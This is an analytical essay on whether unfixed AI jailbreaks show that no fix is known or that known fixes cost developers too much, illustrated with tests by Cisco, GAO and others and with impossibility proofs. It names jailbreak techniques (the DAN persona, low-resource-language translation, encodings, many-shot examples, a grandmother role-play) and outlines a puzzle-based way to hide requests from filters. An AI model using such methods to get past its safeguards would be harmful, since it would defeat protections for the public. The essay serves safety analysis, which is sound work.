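# Telling an unknown fix from an unaffordable one in AI safety

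## What an unfixed failure is taken to show

AI companies sell products they know have faults. A chatbot will usually decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a user who phrases the request oddly enough can often get an answer. Prompts that get past a model's safeguards are called jailbreaks, and developers have known about them since at least 2022. They still worked in July 2026, when researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation and drew out information on biological weapons (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*).

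Faults that last this long invite an explanation, and people who study AI tend to reach for the same one. In its plain form it runs:

1. The developer knows about the failure.
2. The developer has strong reasons to remove it.
3. The failure persists.
4. So nobody knows how to remove it.

The argument is appealing partly because outsiders can check much of it themselves. They can test whether a jailbreak works without access to a company's internal research, which few people have. The conclusion also matters well beyond chatbots, because if rich and motivated firms cannot stop today's models from giving instructions for making weapons, the prospects for controlling much more capable systems look poor.

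An unfixed failure does not show that no fix is known. A developer may know a fix, meaning a change to the model, its training or its deployment that would reduce the failure, and leave it unused because it would reduce capability, convenience or revenue too much. From the outside, this looks the same as when nobody has found a fix.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from an enormous sample of the internet, including dangerous passages. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests, so developers add one, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers to test questions, some of which are harmful, and further training makes the highly rated answers more likely. For harmful questions, the highly rated answer is a refusal. Because the model learns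 to refuse from examples rather than from a rule written into the program, the developer has to test how far that tendency extends to requests unlike the examples.

Many developers put a second barrier around the model, called a safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system that blocks requests or outputs it judges dangerous. Quanta Magazine explains that a company can use such a filter to stop a forbidden prompt before it reaches the model, without retraining the model. This is why particular jailbreaks often stop working soon after they become public. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists human feedback, filters on user instructions and separate attack-detecting AI among the known defences. It also reports a finding by the US standards institute NIST and others that nobody can fully secure an AI system.

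Failures can do more harm in AI agents than in chatbots, because agents make and adjust plans on their own and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account. A jailbroken agent can send a fraudulent email that a jailbroken chatbot could only draft. Agents can also go wrong without a malicious user, by obeying an instruction that somebody has planted in a web page they read.

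### The argument from jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a February 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, states the inference unusually clearly. It argues against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will converge on human values because those values appear throughout their training data. If that view were right, the author argues, "don't help people cause obvious serious harm" should be among the easiest lessons to teach, because the rule is simple, it is all over the internet, and skilled researchers have spent years training models to follow it.

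The author considers only requests that are unmistakably harmful, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, and rules out innocent explanations for why models still comply. The model has read enough to recognise the request as bad. No human rater rewarded a sarin recipe, so the training signal was correct. And the companies, the author writes, face "huge economic/regulatory/reputational incentives to solve jailbreaks (at least in appearance)". Yet users have got round refusals by telling the model to play a character called DAN, who can "Do Anything Now"; by translating the request into Zulu or Scots Gaelic; by putting it in the past tense, in a computer encoding or inside a data file; and by supplying hundreds of fake examples in which the model complied. When developers patch one trick, users find another, and they jailbreak new models within a couple of days. The author concludes that the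 models learned narrow stand-ins for the intended rule, which work on requests like those in training and fail on others. Researchers call this inner misalignment, and the author considers it "real evidence against the claim that alignment is easy or natural".

The remark about incentives is short but important to the argument, because it is meant to rule out the possibility that jailbreaks persist simply because companies have not bothered to fix them. But an incentive is only what a company would gain from having no jailbreaks. Whether the company fixes them also depends on what the fix would cost, which the argument never mentions. A firm that stood to lose a hundred million dollars a year from jailbreaks, and a billion from the fix, would tolerate the jailbreaks despite its huge incentive to end them.

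The author's hedge, "at least in appearance", leaves another gap in the argument, because looking as if it has solved jailbreaks costs a company much less than solving them. A company that wanted only the appearance would patch the attacks that had reached the newspapers and leave the rest. That would produce the cycle of patch and break that the author describes, but so would not knowing of any general remedy.

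It is also unclear whether the incentives are huge. GAO takes nearly the opposite view, that developers' incentives are mainly to improve performance and less to deal with malicious use. However, regulators can evidently impose serious consequences for a jailbreak. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, noted in June that a "jailbreak" (his quotation marks) had got Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 banned under an export control.

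Part of the argument holds whatever a fix would cost. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Zulu, that shows something about what its training taught. A fix can also stop a failure without improving the model's values. A classifier that caught every sarin question would leave the model behind it as ready to answer as before. So the author may well be right that refusal training does not instil the rule. But concluding that nobody can keep sarin recipes from users is a further step, and it requires an estimate of what keeping them from users would cost.

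Commenters under the LessWrong post mostly disputed other parts of the argument. One cited a mathematical proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable, then reread the paper and withdrew the strongest version of the claim. Another replied that the existence of an input that beats a defence proves little, since every password is such an input, and that defenders only need to make these inputs hard enough to find. That reply concerns the attacker's effort and doesn't address what a tougher defence would cost the developer. Commenters also disagreed about gullibility. One argued that a model that gives out a napalm recipe because the user claims a dead grandmother used to sing it as a lullaby has been tricked but has kept its morals.

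### Earlier and later versions

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, after working hard to stop it from producing anything offensive or dangerous. Users soon got it to explain how to hotwire a car by putting the request in base 64, a way of encoding text. By December some commentators had concluded that the leading AI companies did not know how to control their own systems. They reasoned that OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that would not say embarrassing things to journalists, used the best methods it had, and failed.

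There was a little more evidence than the failure itself. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had needed about six thousand corrected examples to halve the rate at which a story-writing model produced violent text. That figure shows how hard the problem was to fix, but a developer with more money could have kept paying for examples. Some of the drawbacks of pressing harder were visible even then. In one exchange about whether men are taller than women on average, ChatGPT gave an inoffensive falsehood instead of the true answer. Sceptics quickly offered the rival explanation that OpenAI could have removed the unwanted material from the training data, but had chosen the cheaper course of training on nearly everything and suppressing the results.

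A recent example from government auditors is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, which covers secret tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Investigators sought help planning a bombing from two of the chatbots and an attack on the electricity grid from the other two. Each chatbot's safeguards activated at some point, through refusals, deletions or an account suspension, but each chatbot still supplied usable information in less than twelve hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Kevin Walsh of GAO concluded from the results that the chatbots are "not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

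That is hard to dispute if read literally, but the tests don't support it as a claim about what the companies are *able* to do. The investigators tested only the safeguards that the companies had chosen to deploy, so they learned nothing about stricter ones. The auditors also agreed with Anthropic that they had run too few trials for statistical significance. OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The auditors' report contains no independent verification of that result. If it holds, then by the autumn OpenAI could change some of what had looked like a lack of control in the spring. It would also help to know how many harmless requests the newer model refuses.

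*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its first piece of evidence is a 2023 statement by Leike and Sutskever, writing for OpenAI, that they had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI. This is better evidence that a fix is unknown than a jailbreak is, because the developer admits ignorance outright and nobody has to infer it from what the developer leaves undone. But the admission concerns systems far beyond present chatbots, so it cannot explain why present chatbots can still be jailbroken.

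### The opposite reading

Other observers attribute the same persistent failures to unwillingness. Their favourite example is *Dark LLMs*, by Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. The researchers began with a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier, which still worked on many leading models. They developed it into a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks whole classes of harmful behaviour, and it got past the filters of nearly every model they tried. When they wrote to several of the companies, some never replied, and others answered that the problem fell outside the scope of their bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

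Fire and colleagues called the response "underwhelming" and did not go further into motives, but the press did. Landymore's headline for the technology site Futurism, *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, continues "and the Companies Don't Care", and the subheading reads "They're barely even trying to contain it."

This inference reverses the first. It assumes that a fix is available and concludes that the will is missing, and like the LessWrong argument, it leaves out the cost. The Ben-Gurion paper lists several remedies: training data without harmful content, "LLM firewalls" that screen prompts and outputs, methods that make a finished model forget dangerous material, and continuous testing by friendly attackers. It gives no cost for any of them. A company could deploy some of these measures at once, but at least one is unfinished, since the paper recommends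 forgetting methods with the proviso "if perfected".

The messages may also have gone unanswered because they never reached the right people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they find. They add that companies "can usually implement a fix" once they know of a jailbreak. This would support the case for indifference if fixing one jailbreak prevented others, but it doesn't. In June 2026 the British security firm Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised images with a small change to a well-known prompt. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC ran the story, and Mindgard's researchers then claimed to have found other ways round, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). OpenAI's response counts against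 plain indifference, though it followed the BBC's coverage. There is further evidence that people at these companies are trying in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI. Going by how long his team needs to break them, the speaker judges that certain safeguards are "improving quite a lot", though all remain vulnerable.

### The missing price

Suppose a company runs a homework chatbot, and testers find that it sometimes explains how to make a poisonous gas. The company could make the chatbot refuse every chemistry question. That would stop the dangerous answers, but it would also make the chatbot useless to chemistry students, who would move to a rival. So the company lets it keep answering, patches the worst prompts and accepts the remaining failures. The company knows a fix and would like the failure gone, but the fix would cost it more than the failure does. A year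 later, the testers find the failure still there and wrongly report that the company cannot control its product, while a journalist wrongly reports that it does not care.

When a developer knows about a failure and has not deployed a fix, one possible explanation is that no fix is known. Cost is a confound, a second possible explanation that weakens the inference to the first. How much it weakens that inference depends on how often developers leave workable fixes unused. The relevant costs are the developer's own. A poisoning would harm the victims far more than the company, so a fix can be worthwhile for society even if it isn't for the firm that has to deploy it.

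Real safeguards involve milder versions of the chemistry rule. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). All but two of the models gave something useful. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2 per cent of the time, and users who claimed to be safety researchers got one 16.9 per cent of the time. The group's founder, Adam Hadley, said that such a model "has not been made safe. It has been made polite." He may be right, but a chatbot usually cannot check who is typing. A developer could close the gap by refusing self-described researchers as firmly as self-described terrorists, but this would also turn away the real researchers among its customers. The gap might be a defect that nobody knows how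 to fix or something developers accept in order to serve those customers, and the percentages are consistent with either. How much the two models that provisionally passed count as evidence depends on whether they are any good for ordinary work.

Defenders of the original inference could fairly reply that nobody doubted a company could stop jailbreaks by ruining its product. "Solve", they would say, means solve with acceptable tradeoffs, and the chemistry rule doesn't do that. But this reply changes the conclusion from "nobody knows how to do this" to "nobody knows how to do this with tradeoffs developers will accept". Which tradeoffs developers will accept depends on their rivals, their customers and the law as well as on the state of the science.

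The right response to an unfixed failure depends on whether a fix is unknown or unaffordable. If nobody knows a fix, research is needed, and firms could comply with a law requiring the failure's removal only by withdrawing the product. If a fix exists but costs too much, research can still help by finding a cheaper one, but so can liability for the damage, or a rule that binds all competitors at once so that none loses users by going first. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests, responded to the results by calling for legislation, MeriTalk reported. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments and companies to publish which models do well in safety tests, arguing that "Informed buyers move companies faster than rules do", as The National quotes it. Pressure from lawmakers or buyers works best on companies that already have something safer to offer but have been putting off the expense.

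## What counts as a fix, and when a fix is known

A company can end any failure of an AI system by switching the system off, which requires no new discovery. So it is never literally true that "no fix is known" for a failure. People who say this must mean that no known fix preserves what they want to keep.

Writers on AI safety occasionally list the option of not building a system at all. An online essay, *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, recommends careful design and plenty of testing, then adds in brackets that a company could "just" decide not to develop the system. It counts this among the costly proposals. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider the milder option of building nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. They accept that this would work, since systems of that kind cannot cause a catastrophe, but call it "not a viable safety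 proposal" because better systems are so valuable that many developers would go on building them.

### Three settings

You can't say whether a fix is known until you settle what counts as the failure, how rare it must become, and what the change must leave intact. A change can still count as a fix if it sacrifices something you didn't require it to preserve.

Nobody knows how to fix the homework chatbot that sometimes explains how to make a poisonous gas when all three demands are set high. The chatbot must give no help towards making such a gas, whoever asks and however they phrase the request, and pupils must still be able to ask about anything on the chemistry syllabus in their own words.

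The company could relax one demand at a time. If an answer counts as a failure only when it names, in plain English, the ingredients of one of twenty listed gases, a simple word filter will stop every failure, but it will also block many lessons on household cleaning products. If failures are allowed to happen rarely, the company can hire chemists to read every chemistry answer before the pupil sees it. The chemists will miss a few disguised recipes, and pupils will wait an hour for help at a price few parents would pay. If pupils don't need to ask questions in their own words, the company can replace the chatbot with a menu of two thousand questions and answers that a chemist has checked. Pupils can't get a recipe from a menu that doesn't contain one, but the company would then be offering a textbook instead of a chatbot.

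Each change turned an unknown fix into a known one with drawbacks, without any advance in computer science. But some of the changes are easier to defend than others. The word filter succeeds only because the failure has been redefined as something less worth preventing, and a pupil can get round it by asking for the answer in French. A company that mainly wants to look safe has a reason to change the definition of failure in particular, because customers notice slow answers and missing features but seldom read definitions.

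### Four states of knowledge

Once the three settings are fixed, a failure can be in one of four states:

1. A fix is provably impossible, because a theorem rules out any change that would meet the settings.
2. A fix is not known. No theorem forbids one, but nobody has a candidate.
3. A fix is proposed but unproven. It may have worked in a small study, but nobody has shown that it works on a full-sized model, or against attackers who adapt to it.
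4. A fix is known but costly. The developer could deploy it now and has good evidence that it would work, but would have to give up something it values.

A known, cheap fix usually gets deployed, so the failure it addresses rarely lasts. For example, companies readily adopted the human feedback training that teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests, because it also makes the models more helpful and stops them from insulting customers. Dung and Mai therefore do not count unwillingness to pay for this training among its weaknesses.

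Much of the research literature on safety belongs in the third state. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the theory that the truth is easier to defend. Dung and Mai know of no case in which anyone has built debate into a highly capable general system, and they cannot say whether it would be expensive. In another method, iterated amplification, a person breaks each hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems to solve. No leading system has been trained this way, which Dung and Mai attribute to the cost of having a person divide up every task. Iterated amplification is thus both unproven and expensive, so it is easy to misclassify. A developer that declines to use it may be avoiding the expense, but it is not rejecting a known fix.

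### What the impossibility proofs rule out

If a theorem showed that nobody could stop jailbreaks, the question of cost would hardly arise. Two recent results can give that impression.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that read a prompt before it reaches the model. Its proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for locking a message quickly so that opening it takes a fixed, long computation. In one version, the solver must square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number *n*. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know the two primes that multiply to give *n*. Everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so adding more computers doesn't help.

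An attacker can hide a harmful request behind such a puzzle. Software that writes prompts uses random digits to make its choices. The attacker replaces those digits with the disguised puzzle and the encrypted request, which also look random. The resulting prompt reads like an ordinary, harmless one. A model that can recover the digits from the prompt, and has time to solve the puzzle, recovers the request and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

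The result assumes that the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the filter is much weaker than the model and has no access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also concerns a vulnerable model that Ball and colleagues constructed for the proof, with a special mode for finding and solving hidden puzzles. They cite evidence that present models also behave differently in different contexts, but acknowledge that this falls short of their construction. They also require the filter to let innocent prompts through with high probability, because rejecting every prompt is a fix that always exists and would otherwise refute the theorem.

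Ball and colleagues conclude from this that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's, along with access to its internals. Developers mostly use filters far smaller than the models they protect, partly because large ones would be slow and expensive. The theorem would not apply to a developer that ran a filter as powerful as its model and let it inspect the weights. The filter might still fail, but there is no proof that it must.

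A companion theorem covers filters on the model's output, even filters that run longer than the model. It concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A nerve agent recipe in plain English is surely closer to harm that is easy to recognise.

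The other result comes from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, who claims that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that defeats them. The proof is in a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's article in May 2026. NIST announced the result with the words "we can never render AI completely unassailable using conventional security models".

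The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's later version of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. For any number *n*, some forbidden prompts can be printed only by programs more than *n* bits long, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer. If a checker could prove this about a particular prompt, a program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found a prompt with such a proof, and print that prompt. This search program needs only a few fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down, so for large *n* it is much shorter than *n* bits. It would then have printed a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. So for large *n*, the checker cannot prove about any prompt that printing it requires a program of more than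 *n* bits, although this is true of many prompts.

Vassilev goes directly from an unprovable statement about the length of programs to "adversarial prompts that will evade any policy", and it is hard to see how. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. The same argument also applies to a policy of blocking every prompt, which no prompt can evade. Vassilev would not count that policy as success, since he defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts as well as blocking undesirable ones, but his proof makes no use of the acceptable prompts.

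The claim may still be true, and the record of jailbreaks doesn't contradict it. But it is only a claim that a winning prompt exists, not about how long an attacker would need to find it. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt, and that each new rule makes their work harder because old prompts may stop working. His stated goal, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Although he believes perfect guardrails are impossible, he recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against each one and preparing to recover quickly when one succeeds, and he concedes that this may be expensive.

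A third proof shows more clearly how an impossibility can turn into a cost. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. No set of rules that a machine can check will admit every program that never does a forbidden thing and reject every program that does. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and do the forbidden thing if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled.

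But the gatekeeper can refuse the program, and few users would miss it. Once the gatekeeper may refuse some safe programs, a checkable list can contain every program the gatekeeper must admit and none it must refuse. A time limit also removes the impossibility, because the gatekeeper then has to judge only what a program does before the limit. For some programs, though, checking takes about as long as running them until the limit. Pérez-Acle adds that the theorems describe the worst case, and that random programs rarely cause the problem.

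Impossibility proofs about AI often show that a system can't have every desirable property at once. The results in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on models that make things up, "trade one desirable property off against others". Developers still have to decide what to give up.

### The trade-off curve

Most safeguards can be made stricter or laxer, and a trade-off curve shows the best protection that present methods can achieve at each level of downside. In the invented figures below, the downside is the share of harmless requests that a chatbot refuses, and the protection is how few jailbreak attempts succeed.

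| Harmless requests refused | Jailbreaks that succeed, this year's methods | Jailbreaks that succeed, next year's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the company's chatbot refuses 1 per cent of harmless requests and lets 5 per cent of jailbreaks through. The company could cut jailbreaks to 1 per cent this afternoon by refusing five times as many harmless requests. This moves it along the curve and requires a decision but no new knowledge. Or it could wait for next year's methods, which shift the curve by giving the same protection with no extra refusals. Somebody has to invent those methods first. The bottom row never changes, because a chatbot that refuses everything is effectively switched off.

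The company does not have to use an invention to improve safety. With next year's methods, it could instead cut refusals to a tenth of their present level and let 6 per cent of jailbreaks through. Customers would be delighted. An outsider who tracked only jailbreaks would see the figure rise from 5 to 6 per cent and report that the science had stalled, even though it had improved a great deal that year.

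A company can also do worse than the curve. If it refuses 1 per cent of harmless requests and 10 per cent of jailbreaks succeed, it has failed to install an existing safeguard that would halve the number of successful jailbreaks without refusing any more harmless requests. Real safeguards also require money, cause delays and reduce capability, so counting only refusals is a simplification. Later sections give measured figures for particular fixes.

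### Whether cost is just difficulty

An engineer could object to separating unknown fixes from unaffordable ones. Keeping an aircraft in its hangar makes it silent, but doesn't show that anyone knows how to build a silent aircraft. Engineering means getting results within limits of weight, money and time. She would say that a safeguard that ruins the product has failed as engineering, and that its cost is just technical difficulty measured in money.

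The field's term "alignment tax" gives her some support. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of making sure an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one, and counts developers' time, computing and lost performance as well as money. At one extreme, there is no tax, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, aligning the system destroys all its performance, so "you either deploy an unaligned system, or you don't get any benefit", in LessWrong's words. Switching the system off is an example of this second extreme. It would be natural to judge how hard a problem is by the size of its tax.

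The idea of an alignment tax came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. According to the EA Forum, Christiano distinguishes two main approaches to the tax. One is to find ways to pay it, for instance by persuading individual developers or helping them to coordinate. The other is to make it smaller. Cost is different from technical difficulty, because rival companies could agree to pay the tax without anyone learning anything new.

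Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, he roughly guessed this at 5 to 20 per cent of what the base model had cost to develop. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which had fallen at OpenAI from about nine months to three as the company reused its data and code. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. It rates one family of methods, which trains advanced systems to have human values, as likely to do very well on performance but badly on speed. Whether a company can adopt a fix can therefore depend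 on how much delay it can accept.

Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing a model needs at the time of use to recover its lost performance. If the model must write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. A filter as large as the model it guards, which is roughly what Ball and colleagues ask for, would add about the same amount of computing. Leike writes that even a 10 per cent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper rival. But he thinks a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and have no customers. For example, if a developer's alignment research would take 1 per cent of the cost of a new system before tax, a tax of 1,000 per cent would raise that to 11 per cent, which is a lot of money but no obstacle in principle.

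The two uses in Leike's comparison can involve the same method and the same state of science, yet the objection would count the method as a failure in the shop and a success in the laboratory. It would also imply that the problem becomes technically easier when a competitor goes bankrupt. It is better to state a difficulty together with what a fix is allowed to sacrifice. "Nobody can fix jailbreaks" means very little without that limit, but "Nobody can hold jailbreaks to 1 per cent while refusing no more than 1 per cent of harmless requests" is a claim about the state of knowledge that a new method could refute.

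The engineer is right about extreme cases. A model accepts prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a developer could in principle test them all, but Vassilev observes that the Earth lacks the resources. The engineer would be right to object if someone called such testing a known but costly fix. Some costs also come from the method itself, such as the computing that a powerful filter uses. These would remain if every rival adopted the same filter, whereas the developer would no longer lose customers to a laxer rival.

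Whether a fix is affordable also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. A fix to the homework chatbot could be too expensive for the company but worthwhile for society, because the victims of a poisoning bear most of the harm. Conversely, a company may readily impose a filter that costs it almost nothing but inconveniences thousands of students who have nowhere else to go.

Dung and Mai suspect the difference between an unknown fix and an unaffordable one matters a great deal for the most dangerous systems. In their tentative analysis, nearly all the methods that are cheap to add to present models would fail under the same conditions, so using several together gives less protection than it seems to. Iterated amplification avoids most of those conditions, and so does a proposal called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Both carry a high tax, which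 private companies are unlikely to pay because they fear falling behind. Dung and Mai think well-funded public projects might pay it. Nobody has shown that either method would work at full scale, so a public project would have to fund research as well as the known cost of the method.

### Consensus and implementation

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a University of Oxford review, sorts unsolved problems into three groups, and comes close to separating not knowing what to do from not doing it. The first group reflects a lack of scientific or technical consensus. The second consists of shortcomings in implementation, where people seem to agree on what to do but have not done it properly. The third arises where AI fits badly with established risk management, the methods that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to decide how much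 danger is acceptable.

The review lists nine open problems about reducing risk and attributes only two to a lack of consensus. One is how to make unlearning last, since determined users can restore the dangerous knowledge it suppresses in a finished model. The other is how to steer a model's behaviour reliably while it is running. Both have proposed fixes that remain unproven. The review assigns these two problems to developers' technical teams and outside researchers, but brings in regulators and standards bodies for the two problems of implementation, poor documentation and patchy reporting of serious incidents.

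The remaining five problems, including what to do about jailbreaks, fall under the bad fit with risk management. For jailbreaks, the review's question is how a company should decide what risk to accept when its tests give only partial assurance.

Documentation and incident reports may help people to act, but as the review says, neither removes a hazard directly. The review therefore names no technical safeguard that experts agree on and developers have merely neglected to install. That is some support for the view that good fixes are scarce, though not much, because Ziosi and colleagues describe their list as illustrative, and they have no category for safeguards that work but are too expensive or make a model much less useful. Unlearning, for example, would count as lacking consensus whether it had no drawbacks or removed half of a model's skill in biology. The review mentions such drawbacks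 within its other categories, as when it gives expense as one reason why filtering training data is difficult, or warns that guardrails can get in the way of legitimate use.

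## How far non-adoption supports the claim that no fix is known

Outsiders seldom see which fixes a developer has considered or what each would cost. Usually they see only non-adoption, meaning that the developer knows about a failure and has not deployed a fix. This is some evidence that no fix is known, but its strength varies widely from one failure to another.

### What the premises prove

With its assumptions spelled out, the argument from non-adoption runs:

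1. The developer knows about the failure.
2. It would gain something by removing the failure.
3. It would adopt any known fix that cost it less than that gain.
4. It has adopted none.
5. So every fix it knows of would cost it at least as much as it would gain.

If a developer would adopt any fix it knew to be worth the cost, then non-adoption shows that it knows of no such fix. That is true if the developer knows no fixes at all, but it is equally true if it knows six and all of them cost too much. To conclude that no fix is known, the argument also needs the premise that any fix the developer knew would be worth the cost. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* cites "huge" incentives, but these don't establish that premise because they don't account for what a fix would cost.

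The first premise can also be false. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a study of language models trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A company that relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Organisations can also avoid finding out about problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, cites research on Japan's nuclear industry, where governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. If a developer hasn't noticed a failure, the fact that it persists isn't evidence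 of whether anyone could fix it.

### From proof to probability

When developers know about a failure and leave it unfixed, that doesn't prove that no fix is known, but it can make this more likely. Imagine 200 failures, all familiar to the developers responsible. A fix is known for 100 of them and not for the other 100. One in ten of the known fixes would cost its developer more than it is worth. Developers deploy the other 90, which leaves 110 unfixed failures, 100 of them with no known fix. An observer who comes across one of the 110 can therefore be about 91 per cent confident that no fix is known.

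Now suppose that nine in ten of the known fixes cost too much. Developers deploy only ten, so 190 failures remain. The same 100 have no known fix, but they are now only 53 per cent of the remaining failures. In both cases the observer sees a failure that nobody has fixed, but should draw very different conclusions about whether a fix is known.

The general formula needs two probabilities. Let *k* be the probability, before anyone looks at what the developer has done, that a fix is known. Let *q* be the probability that a known fix costs the developer more than it is worth to the developer. If several fixes are known, *q* concerns the cheapest. When no fix is known, non-adoption is certain, because there is nothing to adopt. When a fix is known, non-adoption has probability *q*, assuming for now that developers adopt every worthwhile fix. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability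 in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(not known | not adopted) = (1 − *k*) / ((1 − *k*) + *kq*)

The strength of the evidence depends only on *q*. Statisticians measure it with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely an observation is under one explanation than under another. Here the factor is 1/*q*. Multiplying the prior odds that no fix is known by this factor gives the new odds. The figures below start from even odds (*k* = 0.5) and are illustrations, not estimates for any real failure.

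| Chance that a known fix costs too much (*q*) | Bayes factor for "not known" (1/*q*) | Probability that no fix is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

In the bottom row, the observation raises the probability of ignorance only from 50 to 53 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting point. Someone who thinks it 90 per cent likely that a fix is known, and who sets *q* at 0.1, ends up 53 per cent confident that no fix is known. The evidence was strong, but they started at only 10 per cent. Someone who starts 90 per cent confident that no fix is known, and who sets *q* at 0.9, ends up at 91 per cent. That matches the top row of the table, but here the evidence added only one percentage point. They may still sincerely cite the unfixed failure as the reason for their view.

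If only affordable changes counted as fixes, *q* would be zero, and non-adoption would prove that no fix is known. But that proof would only restate the conclusion of the five-step argument.

### Losses that fall on other people

The value of *q* depends on how much the developer would gain from a fix. Suppose, again for illustration, that the cheapest known fix for a failure is equally likely to cost anything from nothing to $100 million a year. If the failure costs the developer $90 million a year, the chance that the fix is too expensive is one in ten, and the Bayes factor is 10. If the failure costs it $10 million a year, the chance is nine in ten, and the factor is 1.1. Non-adoption is therefore strongest as evidence that no fix is known when the failure badly hurts the developer itself. A sudden rise in the developer's gain, as when a jailbreak brings an export ban, is especially useful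 to an observer because it lowers *q* while the state of the science stays the same.

Suppose the homework chatbot occasionally gives out recipes for poisonous gas and also gives a free lifetime subscription to any pupil who asks in rhyme. Both faults remain a year after the company learned of them. The subscription fault is much better evidence that the company doesn't know a fix, because it loses money each time the chatbot gives away a subscription. The gas recipes could do far more harm, but mostly to people who have never paid the company, so it has less financial reason to fix them.

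Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of gap as a market failure. Private companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the potential harms of AI fall on third parties. Their example is a system that makes intimate images of people without their consent, where the psychological and social harm to victims isn't included in the cost of developing the product. Suppose such images do $50 million of harm a year to victims and cost the company $2 million in complaints and lost custom. A $5 million filter would prevent harm worth about ten times its price, but the company would still be better off without it.

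This makes it easy to misjudge *q*. A company counts only the part of the harm that comes back to it as lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity. People who hear of a dangerous failure tend to think about the total harm, and so conclude that any company would fix it if it could. For the failures that outsiders find most shocking, non-adoption can be the weakest evidence that no fix is known.

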